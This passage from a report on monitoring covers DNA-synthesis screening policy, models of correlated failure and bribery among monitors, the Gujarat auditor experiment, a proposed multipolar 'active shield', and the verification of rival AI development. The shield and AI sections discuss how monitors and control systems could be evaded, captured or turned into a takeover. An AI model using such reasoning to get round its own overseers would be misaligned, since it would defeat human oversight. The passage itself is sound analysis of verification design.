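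It is therefore unclear what American laboratories must do in the meantime. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from an advocacy group that wants mandatory screening, says that companies supplying federally funded researchers "already must screen" to comply with the 2025 order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says that the order revoked the earlier requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. The second account fits the health department's page better. Even if some duty to screen remains, it will be hard to enforce while the government is rewriting the rules.

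Either way, the funding condition does not apply to a private company that pays for its own research. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the White House science office to approach Congress early, because the government needs clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded work, including on benchtop machines. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the health department already recommends that makers of these machines check sequences and verify that their customers are legitimate, but this guidance is not legally binding.

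In December 2025 Sherman and colleagues wrote that no laws or standards required anyone to screen for dangerous sequences. They made no exception for the United Kingdom or the European Union. A British analysis that ARI cites estimated that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely the analyst thinks a very rare disaster is, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the low cost of screening.

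Providers can sell to customers in other countries, so national rules may leave gaps. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) considers a shared minimum standard. Baum and colleagues argue that members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, may already have a duty to require screening. Article IV obliges them to take "any necessary measures" to stop people developing or acquiring biological weapons on their territory. The argument is stronger now that free tools exist, because a government can no longer easily claim that screening is too expensive. But Article IV does not mention DNA orders, and each government decides for itself what is necessary.

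On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking American lawmakers to require both screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Records would help investigators trace dangerous DNA after an attack, but an archive of every customer's orders would also tempt thieves and spies. Baum and colleagues suggest storing only encrypted records and dividing the old keys among trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for a virus that nobody had known was dangerous when the customer bought the DNA.

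## When watchers collude: models and a field experiment on auditors

Dividing monitoring among several authorities helps only if they don't all fail, or all take bribes to stay silent, at the same time. Probability theory can quantify a shared weakness. Economists have worked out how an employer might stop inspectors from taking bribes, and an experiment in India tested some of these remedies on real auditors.

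### The cost of a shared weakness

If three monitors each miss 30 per cent of violations, and their failures are independent, 2.7 per cent of violations get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Now suppose some shared fault blinds all three in 10 per cent of cases, although each monitor still catches 70 per cent overall. All its successes must come from the other 90 per cent of cases. In those it catches 70 ÷ 90, or about 78 per cent, and misses about 22 per cent. The chance that all three miss a violation is then

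0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.10 + 0.01 = 11 per cent

The system misses about four times as many violations, but testing the monitors one at a time won't reveal this because each monitor's individual record is unchanged. To detect the shared fault, a tester would have to plant the same violations in front of all three and count how often none of them notices. In 1,000 such tests, all three would fail about 27 times if they were independent and about 110 times if they shared the fault.

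The same reasoning applies to capture. Under a three-of-five threshold scheme, like the one for dividing a secret key, misuse requires three corrupt key-holders. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of capture. If the captures are independent, the chances are:

- exactly three captured: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 per cent (there are ten ways to choose three people from five)
- exactly four captured: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045 per cent
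- all five captured: 0.1⁵ = 0.001 per cent

If five holders each have a 10 per cent risk of being captured, and those risks are independent, the chance that three or more are captured is about 0.9 per cent. The chance is higher if a shared cause, such as a court order that binds them all or a supplier with secret owners, as at Crypto AG, captures all five 5 per cent of the time. If each holder's overall risk is still 10 per cent, its risk in the other 95 per cent of cases is 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3 per cent. The chance that three or more are captured separately in those cases is only about 0.13 per cent, so the overall chance of three or more captures is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013, or about 5.1 per cent.

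Requiring four holders to agree lowers the risk of misuse from 0.86 to 0.05 per cent when captures are independent, but only from 5.1 to 5.0 per cent when they share a cause. Choosing holders with different governments, suppliers and funders would help more than raising the threshold.

### Backups that know about each other

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case for giving government agencies overlapping duties, which reformers tended to regard as waste. He borrowed from engineering the idea that unreliable parts can form a reliable system, because each independent backup multiplies the chance of total failure by its own chance of failing. He saw the American constitution, with its separate branches and its federal and state governments, as this kind of design.

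After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts applied similar reasoning to American nuclear plants and called for more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a plant less secure. He gave three reasons, two of which arise because guards, unlike spare parts, know about each other.

Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards may not make a site more secure. The first is shirking. A guard who knows that four colleagues are watching the same fence may watch it less carefully. The second is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. A manager with a large guard force might postpone repairs to the fence. The third is that a backup can itself cause a failure that defeats the rest of the system. Institutional Investor repeats his example of an aircraft with two additional engines, which is less likely to lose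 all its power but more likely to have an engine explode. Extra guards similarly increase the chance that one of them works for the attackers. The danger is real, because guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts that one database recorded at guarded non-nuclear sites, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*.

The size of these effects matters a great deal. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed only that assumption, so that each newcomer reduces the others' effectiveness by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. If one successful guard is enough to stop the attack, the chances of stopping it are as follows:

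| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 15 per cent | Each newcomer reduces effectiveness by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the proportional versions more plausible, since many sites have large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect six guards to be useless. But he says there are no public data on the strength of any of these effects. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) ran a computer simulation that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-cause errors and shirking. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how strong the effects are in practice.

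Bunn also explains why extra guards might make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants told investigators that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. With enough colleagues beside them, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a small international monitor may be more willing to contradict a superpower if two others have already published the same finding.

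A larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but 20 guards could probably manage without him. They could also work in pairs, so that nobody is alone with dangerous material. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. How much extra monitors help depends on what one traitor can do. One corrupt laboratory out of ten can leak a secret that all ten hold, but it can't hide a spill that the other nine can report.

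Shirking is more likely among monitoring agencies than among guards at the same fence, because agencies can plan it and justify it as efficiency. The IAEA already plans its inspections around ABACC's, which is harmless as long as ABACC's work is as good as the IAEA believes.

Bunn suggests measuring the effects in mock attacks, which American nuclear plants already run with harmless laser weapons. The guards know when a test is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. Planted violations would test monitors better if the monitors could not tell them from real ones.

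### What it costs to buy silence

The calculations above treat capture as a matter of chance, but monitors can also be bribed, and adding monitors can raise the total cost of bribing them. Suppose a factory on the lake saves $900,000 by secretly dumping solvent, and any one of three laboratories could prove it. The towns offer $350,000 to the first laboratory that does. To keep all three quiet, the owner has to pay each of them at least the reward it is giving up, for a total of at least $1,050,000, which is more than the dumping saves. With only one laboratory, the towns would have to offer more than $900,000 to deter the dumping.

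More generally, suppose concealment is worth *G* to the violator and any of *n* monitors can expose it for a reward *w*. Silence then costs at least *nw*, and bribery stops being worthwhile when

*w* > *G*/*n*

This result depends on each monitor being able to expose the violation alone. If the towns act only when two laboratories agree, the owner needs to bribe only two of the three, which costs $700,000 and makes dumping profitable again.

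Repeated dealing weakens the deterrent much more. Suppose the factory saves $900,000 every year, and a laboratory that reports it collects the reward once but loses all future bribes. If the laboratory values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a bribe of $35,000 a year for as long as the dumping lasts is worth as much to it as the reward, so the owner can silence all three laboratories for about $105,000 a year. The towns would have to raise the reward above $3 million to prevent this.

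If one company owns all three laboratories, however, it can collect the reward only once, so the factory owner has to outbid one reward instead of three. The towns would again have to offer more than $900,000.

Threats reduce what a watcher gains by reporting. If a laboratory expects to lose $100,000 in business for reporting the factory, it gains only $250,000 by coming forward, and the owner can silence all three laboratories for $750,000. An international monitor may end up worse off if it expects to lose a large contributor or its access to a country after an honest report. The violator may then not have to pay it anything to stay silent.

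Harsher penalties for the violator can also backfire. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), a model of managers and auditors, the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée found that raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. A government hiding a weapons programme might face sanctions or war if discovered, so concealment could be worth more to it than any reward an international organization could pay for exposing it. Rivalry can sometimes replace such a reward. Argentina, for example, would have a strong reason to expose a Brazilian bomb even if nobody paid it.

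### Using one inspector to check another

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) asked what an employer could do if every available inspector would take a bribe. Most economists who had studied inspectors before them had assumed that inspectors honestly served whoever hired them.

In their model, a worker's productivity may be high or low, and the employer cannot tell which. A productive worker can pretend to be slow and keep a surplus, say $100. An inspector always discovers the truth without effort and obtains proof of it. He can hide the proof with the worker's help, but he cannot invent evidence. The worker sets the size of the bribe, pays it only if the inspector reports as agreed, and never pays more than the $100 in total.

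If there is one inspector, the employer has to offer him the full $100 to outbid the worker, and gains nothing by catching the deception. So the employer sends two inspectors, Ana and Ben, at the same time. If their reports differ, the one with proof gets a reward and the other a punishment. The table shows what each inspector gains if the worker offers each of them $50, the reward is $60 and the punishment is as bad as losing $60. The first figure in each cell is Ana's and the second is Ben's.

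| | Ben tells the truth | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| Ana lies | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

If Ben lies, Ana gets $60 for telling the truth and $50 for lying. If he tells the truth, she gets nothing for telling the truth and loses $10 for lying. Each does better by being honest, whatever the other does, but both would end up with more money if both lied than if both told the truth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

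For the scheme to work, the reward must exceed half the surplus (the *G*/*n* rule for two monitors), and the punishment must be at least as large as the bribe. The scheme is cheap because the employer pays no reward when both inspectors tell the truth, which leaves the additional wage as the main expense.

The reward also cannot be more than $100, or the worker and an inspector could profit by staging an exposure and sharing the money. Real monitors might even invent a violation. Kofman and Lawarrée assume this cannot happen, but the forged letters about uranium from Niger show that somebody may fabricate evidence if someone will pay for it.

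To save on wages, the employer might hire Ana first and, when she reports nothing wrong, send Ben only some of the time. In the model, no punishment is severe enough to make up for the missing visits if the inspectors either always know who came first or never know. If all the inspectors take bribes, none of them gets caught, so the punishment doesn't deter them.

Kofman and Lawarrée's solution is to tell Ben on only some visits that he is second, without letting the worker know which visits those are. When Ben knows that he is second, he knows that Ana has lied, because the employer would not have sent him otherwise. He can then be sure of the reward, and the worker cannot afford to match it after bribing Ana. By their formulas, if the employer sends Ben half the time and tells him his position on half of those visits, a reward of $90 and a punishment equivalent to more than $210 would prevent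 bribery.

Two of the model's conditions are hard to meet in global monitoring. In a footnote, Kofman and Lawarrée say that repetition makes collusion more likely and that the inspectors must not communicate. They think an employer with a large pool of inspectors can meet both conditions. But only a few organizations in the world can inspect an enrichment plant, and their staff meet every year. Communication also has benefits. The European intelligence overseers want to talk more because each can see only half of an exchange. Monitors could keep some of the protection against collusion and still gain from talking if they submitted their findings to a neutral office before comparing them.

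In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, both inspectors see everything, but *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) divides the tasks and means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators. The regulators propose the corrupt deals, and the firm accepts them whatever its private characteristics. Under these conditions, competition between the regulators makes collusion easier to prevent and leaves society better off. The result also holds under different timing and different assumptions about what the firm wants.

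A related paper that the two economists wrote in 1994 may explain part of this. As Kofman and Lawarrée summarize it, the more information a regulator has, the faster the profits of corruption grow. Suppose a regulator who knows only a factory's costs could make $10,000 from a secret deal, one who knows only its output could also make $10,000, and one who knows both could make $30,000. Splitting the knowledge between two regulators would reduce the total profits of corruption from $30,000 to $20,000.

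Splitting knowledge among monitors can hide a threat, and this drawback matters more for weapons than for prices. A secret weapons programme may look harmless both to a monitor that sees only the purchases and to one that sees only the buildings.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to undergo environmental audits since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Ordinarily, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator can revoke a dishonest auditor's licence, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

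Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial. It included all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw kept 240 of them in the ordinary system and put 233 under new rules:

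- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges were not eligible to audit the factories themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

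Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories in the ordinary system, so they could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. For dust and smoke particles, most auditors in the ordinary system had evidently cheated by picking a number that was legal but not suspiciously low. Auditors reported 73 per cent of these factories as just inside the legal limit, with readings between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

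| | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just inside the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put just inside the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Firms that had been inventing numbers told the truth much more often when the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work.

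The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, without checks, auditors could just keep the extra money from higher pay, and checks would have less effect if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution reported under the new rules rose sharply when it began. That comparison is weaker than the rest because it relies on timing rather than random assignment.

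About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those in the ordinary system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement was mainly in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the law rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

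This happened because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

The new rules did not increase the share of factories that reported. In each year of the trial, about 30 per cent of the factories under them submitted no report, much as before, and these may have included some of the worst polluters. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. In Kofman and Lawarrée's terms, the colleges always knew that they were second, so the arrangement relied on their honesty. They had no business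 with the factories to protect during the trial, but a permanent scheme would give the two sides time to get to know each other.

### Applying the results to states

The regulator in Gujarat could order a factory to accept an auditor it had not chosen. No outside authority can impose an inspector on a state or make it pay for its own inspection. States would have to agree to similar rules before they knew which of them would dislike the results.

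One option is to choose among qualified inspectors by lot. Existing agreements often do nearly the opposite. Argentina and Brazil, for example, may each object to individual IAEA inspectors. A treaty could limit the number of refusals. Paying inspectors centrally is harder, because most monitoring bodies depend on contributions that a large member can withhold. UNMOVIC was an exception, funded by a share of Iraq's oil income. If members paid their contributions several years ahead, a government could at least not punish a particular report straight away.

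Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy, since a state would only have to admit another team. ABACC and the IAEA now take their samples together. If the IAEA sometimes returned alone a week later and chose its own items, it would check ABACC's work much as the colleges checked the auditors'.

Back-checks are less powerful when violations are rare. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, there was about an 89 per cent chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A monitor covering up a weapons programme might need to falsify only one finding, and a 20 per cent rate of checking would miss it four times out of five. Paying for accuracy has a similar problem, because a monitor that always reports "no violation" will nearly always be right. If the organizers planted test violations among the real samples, a monitor that had stopped looking would fail often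 enough for them to notice.

Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour only where punishment was likely. Factories just over the limit had little to fear from the regulator and barely cut their pollution. A nuclear-armed state with a veto in the Security Council also has little punishment to fear, however honest the inspectors who report on it are.

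## Multipolar active shields: a proposal for monitors that watch one another

The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* describes a "multipolar active shield", a monitoring system that could punish even a great power. Several powers would run it together, watching the world for dangerous technology and watching one another. If one abused its position, the others would use force against it. Nobody has built such a system, and much of the design relies on machines that do not yet exist.

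The term "active shield" comes from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), an early book on nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines with atomic precision. Some of these machines might be replicators, which make copies of themselves. If a replicator and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day. Nobody could organize a defence in that time, so Drexler wanted defensive machines to be in place already, like white blood cells. The Foresight Institute extends the idea to engineered viruses and armed robots, and divides control of the shield among several powers.

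### Small groups and a world authority

The institute expects technology to let smaller and smaller groups kill large numbers of people, a danger it calls "small kills all". A desktop factory that builds with atomic precision might make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is now. Someone who hacked millions of self-driving cars could drive them into crowds. Bostrom's argument for monitoring nearly everyone starts from the same danger.

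A world authority strong enough to stop every such attack would create another danger, which the institute calls "civilization suicide". If one country ruins itself today, others survive and can take over its place and resources, but a world government that ruined itself would ruin everyone. The institute takes this argument from Robin Hanson. Trying to create a world authority might also start a war, because states that feared a takeover would have a reason to attack first. Governments can also be careless with dangerous technology. In 2015 Dugway Proving Ground, an American military site, accidentally sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states.

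### How the shield would work

Monitoring for nuclear tests barely affects ordinary people's privacy, because no private activity resembles a nuclear explosion. Dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology, however, could look much like harmless work, and monitors might have to examine the molecules to tell the two apart. Sensors would need to cover small laboratories everywhere, and the institute admits that even homes might not stay private.

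The institute therefore wants sensors that encrypt what they record and release information only when it meets criteria the powers have agreed on in advance. It compares them to a bomb-sniffing dog, an example borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The dog reacts if a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the bag. Some face-recognition systems can already search an encrypted image for a suspect and report only whether he is in it. They use methods related to those that let SecureDNA check an order without reading it.

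The powers would publish the shield's software and rules, and test them in simulations before switching on any part of the shield. The institute thinks even rivals gain from this openness. The precedent is an offer by the United States to give other nuclear states its inventions for preventing unauthorized launches, since such a launch by any country endangers all of them.

The designers would assume that any part of the shield might become corrupt, so each power would monitor the others' sensors and weapons as well as the outside world. If one power used force illegitimately, the others would join to shut down its part of the system. Robots would do much of the fighting, which worries the institute itself, because a robot built to obey would carry out an illegal order that a soldier could refuse.

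As a first step, the institute wants a recorder in every machine that can kill people. The footage would become public after a delay, perhaps 20 years at first and less later. This might deter an officer who expects to face a court one day, but it would do little to stop a government from using the machines to seize permanent power, because that government would control the courts, and probably the footage, long before the 20 years were up.

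### Brin's alternative: let everyone see everything

David Brin, a science fiction writer, proposed a simpler check on surveillance in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expects cameras to become so common that nobody can prevent powerful people from using them. Brin's corollary to Moore's Law, as London Futurists give it, is that cameras get smaller, cheaper, more numerous and more mobile every year. He proposes letting everyone use them, so that citizens can watch the police as easily as the police watch citizens. This is reciprocal transparency, and the institute calls the watching of those in power "sousveillance", or watching from below.

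The institute rejects the idea partly because it would destroy privacy and expose people to blackmail, but it worries more about power. Equal access to footage does not give people an equal ability to analyse it. A million cameras produce 24 million hours of footage a day, and a person who watched for eight hours would see one three-millionth of it. A government with enough computers could search it all, and the institute fears that this advantage would eventually upset the balance between the strong and the weak. Cheap software would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

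Brin's system has one clear advantage over encrypted sensors, which is that nobody can secretly leak footage that everyone can already see, and anyone can check an accusation against it. Certificate Transparency works this way, but its logs contain no secrets. Brin's openness would apply only to public places, so it would not reveal a virus laboratory in somebody's basement. Extending it indoors would expose everybody's private life to the world, which few people would accept.

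### What happened to ThinThread

The institute's main example of encrypted monitoring by a government is ThinThread, a prototype from the American NSA. According to the institute, William Binney, then a senior NSA official, tried to build a system that would decrypt information about a person only if a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The NSA cancelled it and eventually used a system without these protections.

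Two systems took ThinThread's place. According to *William Binney (intelligence official)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, chose a rival programme, Trailblazer, in 2000. One of his subordinates ended ThinThread's development about three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trailblazer never succeeded, and the NSA cancelled it in 2006 after spending more than $1 billion. Meanwhile, according to the Cato Institute, the NSA was using key parts of ThinThread, with the safeguards removed, to monitor Americans without warrants.

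Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11* reports that Binney and two colleagues, J. Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, retired at the end of October 2001, alarmed that technology they had built for use against foreign threats was being used to monitor Americans. In September 2002 they complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasteful and fraudulent. Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, joined the complaint.

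The government has released the resulting audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), only with heavy deletions. The NSA said the draft had left out important information and contained misleading claims. The auditors replied that they had included all the relevant information, and that many interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. The audit also cites a March 2002 assessment that recommended writing user and technical documentation before deploying ThinThread, so the prototype still needed work.

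Much of the public history comes from people who sympathize with the developers. Pat Eddington, a former CIA analyst, read the complete audit while working for a member of Congress and sued the Defense Department over it in 2017, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). In Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*, he recalls long conversations with the developers. Their claim that ThinThread could have prevented the September 11 attacks remains unproven. The accounts agree more on the encryption and the cancellation, the two points that matter for the shield.

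One agency owned ThinThread's software, employed its staff and collected its data, so the agency's managers could abandon the encryption without asking anyone outside the agency. The institute concedes that any state able to deploy a monitoring system with privacy controls could deploy an equally powerful one without them. The example therefore shows why a shield would need several owners, but it isn't evidence that several owners could make it work.

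### Five blocs and a hidden laboratory

The institute gives no voting rules or numbers, so those in this example are invented. Five blocs, A to E, each have sensors worldwide and an equal share of the enforcement machines. All readings are encrypted, and opening one requires the keys of any three blocs. If a sensor detects something suspicious, the bloc that owns it learns only that there is an alarm. It can then ask the other blocs to help open the reading.

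Suppose bloc A builds a forbidden virus laboratory at home and disables its own sensors nearby. If each of the other four blocs has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the laboratory, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. If B's sensor raises an alarm, B needs two other keys to find out where the laboratory is and what the sensor detected. The four blocs, which together have four times as many machines as A, can then demand entry, cut off trade or threaten force. If A instead jammed all the foreign sensors around the building, the other blocs could use the sudden gap in coverage to work out where to look.

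Suppose A wants to spy on politicians in C. It cannot open the stored readings alone, but it built some of the sensors and could have added a second output that sends unencrypted sound back to A. The other blocs would see nothing unusual. They would discover the spying only if they took the right sensor apart or heard about it from somebody inside A's programme.

The laboratory becomes harder to deal with as more blocs protect it:

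| Blocs in league | Chance that the others all miss the laboratory | Can the others open the evidence? | Can the league open everyone's readings? | Machines: others against league |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6% | Yes, with a key to spare | No | 4 to 1 |
| A and B | 6.4% | Only if all three agree | No | 3 to 2 |
| A, B and C | 16% | No | Yes | 2 to 3 |

If A and B collude, the other three still have enough keys to open the readings, but bribing or frightening any one of them would protect the laboratory. Enforcement would also mean a war between fairly equal sides. If A, B and C collude, D and E will probably detect the laboratory but be unable to open the reading that proves it. The three colluders can also read all of D's secrets, declare D the offender and attack it under the shield's own rules.

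Changing the number of keys required makes one kind of abuse harder and the other easier. If *k* of *n* blocs must agree, a league needs *k* members to read everything and *n* − *k* + 1 to block an investigation. These two numbers add to *n* + 1, which is six for five blocs. Requiring four keys would stop a league of three from spying on everyone, but would let A and B block any investigation by themselves. Requiring all five would let any bloc veto an investigation of its own laboratory.

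### Secret leaks and false readings

The institute itself regards leaks as the hardest part of monitoring. Other powers can see one power's robots seize a town, but they cannot see it copy a file. The operators of an encrypted system must hide what the sensors record and prove that they are not secretly passing it on. The institute calls this "double non-transparency". A cryptographic proof can show that an agreed calculation ran correctly, but it cannot rule out that someone copied the data before the sensor encrypted it.

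Random checks like those in Gujarat would probably fail to catch tampering with only a few sensors. If A tampered with ten of a million sensors and the other blocs took 1,000 apart at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a rigged one.

Insiders could still report abuses, but ThinThread's history would not encourage them. Type Investigations (2013) says that Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and their NSA colleague Thomas Drake endured years of legal harassment after being falsely accused of leaking in 2007. The case against Drake, who had helped the auditors, eventually collapsed, but he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and his NSA career was over. A multipolar shield might protect insiders better if the blocs agreed to shelter one another's whistleblowers, although each bloc would also be tempted to shelter spies and call them whistleblowers.

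False readings could also send robots against an innocent country. The institute's closest model for the shield is Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers copy and check). Its operators can catch each other altering the record, but they cannot tell whether the information entered in it was true. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem.

Chainlink collects the same fact from several sources, so that one faulty source does not decide the result. Augur, a betting market, pays its users to rule on how events turned out, and by the institute's account they settled even contentious bets on the 2020 American election. These methods may be harder to apply to a shield, because very few people would have independent evidence about a molecule in a sealed room, whereas anyone can look up an election result. Sensors from one manufacturer might also all make the same mistake.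 In 2003 the IAEA could spend weeks comparing the letters about uranium from Niger with genuine ones, but a shield that had to stop a fast-growing replicator might have to act within hours.

### The risk of war

The institute wants all the powers to deploy the shield at the same time, because a state that deployed one first could use it to dominate the rest. It hopes that engineers will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it, which would leave time to agree on a design. But a finished design would also let the first state with the right tools start building at once, so its rivals might attack to stop it. The institute says it has "no simple answer to this problem". A scenario in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a similar race between Japan, Europe and the United States, in which military strategists are shaken by what superior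 technology would make possible.

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland, raises the more basic objection that armed forces under separate commands, within reach of one another, contain "the germ" of a war even when their governments have no quarrel. Nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but the paper expects self-replicating weapons factories to reward the side that builds up or strikes first. A multipolar shield would place rival machines close together all over the world. A country might also find it hard to distinguish millions of foreign sensors in its laboratories from the covert spying and sabotage devices the paper warns about.

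Self-replicating factories and nuclear weapons both weaken the usual defence of joint force, which is that the threat alone would be enough because nobody would fight against four-to-one odds. If A secretly doubled its arsenal twice, it would match the other four blocs combined, and a third doubling would give it twice as many machines as they had. If each doubling took a month, the others would have two months to detect the build-up, agree that it was real and act. A bloc that expected to lose could still destroy its opponents' cities with nuclear weapons, so the other blocs might prefer to tolerate one hidden laboratory.

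The institute points to existing alliances as models, including the nuclear sharing arrangement to which Turkey, Germany and Italy belong. But the United States, a much stronger member, owns the shared weapons, and the alliance exists mainly to deter outsiders. It therefore provides little evidence about whether several equals would fight one of their own. The institute also hopes that trade will restrain governments. British merchants, for example, argued for peace with the American colonies when they were losing money. According to IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, advanced nanotechnology threatens trade as well as nuclear deterrence. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, its merchants would lose much of their reason to oppose a war.

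### Whether the shield would become a single controller

The institute admits its "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It still argues for trying, because governments will probably automate surveillance and enforcement anyway, and systems that develop without a plan may have no internal controls. This is a good reason to build controls into existing surveillance, but a weaker reason to create a worldwide robot force, which might make a takeover easier.

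Even if five blocs kept their independence, a small country outside them would face a single controller. Foreign sensors would monitor its laboratories, and it would have no key and no vote. If the blocs agreed on its guilt, it would have nowhere to appeal. The blocs would also follow the same rules and probably run the same software. Any mistake in the published software that outside experts missed would be a common cause of failure across the whole shield.

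Critics of the shield have not found a safe alternative either. The Maryland paper concludes that the world will ultimately need an "integrated international security system", which might bring back the dangers of a single authority. It predicts that the agreements leading to such a system will be fragile if countries keep threatening each other. A writer in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's original active shields "seemingly suicidal", then described his own proposal, a "superswarm", as "in its own way, insane".

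Some parts of the design do not require joint force. The institute favours a proposal by the writer Rob Reid for scientists around the world to publish shared maps of dangerous pathogens, similar to weather maps. These could warn of an outbreak early without giving anybody new weapons, though they would not reveal a laboratory until it had released a pathogen.

Drexler's later essay, *Security without Dystopia*, also leaves action to human decision-makers. He cites agreements that let the United States and the Soviet Union fly surveillance aircraft over each other's military sites, with limits on the flights and cameras. The two countries also left their missile silos open to view from satellites. Neither had to trust the other or help run a shared army. However, they were looking for missiles, which are large and belong to governments. A small group with a dangerous virus would have nothing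 an aircraft could photograph.

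## Mutual verification of AI development

Training one of the most powerful AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which run for months in large data centres. Satellite photographs can show the buildings but not what the chips are computing. If rival governments agreed to limit dangerous AI work, they would need another way to check that everyone was complying. Researchers have described in detail how governments might do this without revealing their secrets, though much of the equipment needed does not exist yet.

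### What each side wants to know and to hide

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the long calculation that sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Governments could regulate both. They might require developers to test each new model for dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, before releasing it widely. They might also ban training above a certain size, or restrict models built for military use. If only one country obeyed such rules, it could fall behind its rivals and still suffer from their mistakes, so it would want evidence that its rivals were obeying too.

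An inspector who can see everything in a data centre can also steal model weights, training code and customers' data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. A monitoring device that a rival attaches to the chips might contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. In a mutual arrangement, every government would have these fears about its own data centres while demanding access to everyone else's.

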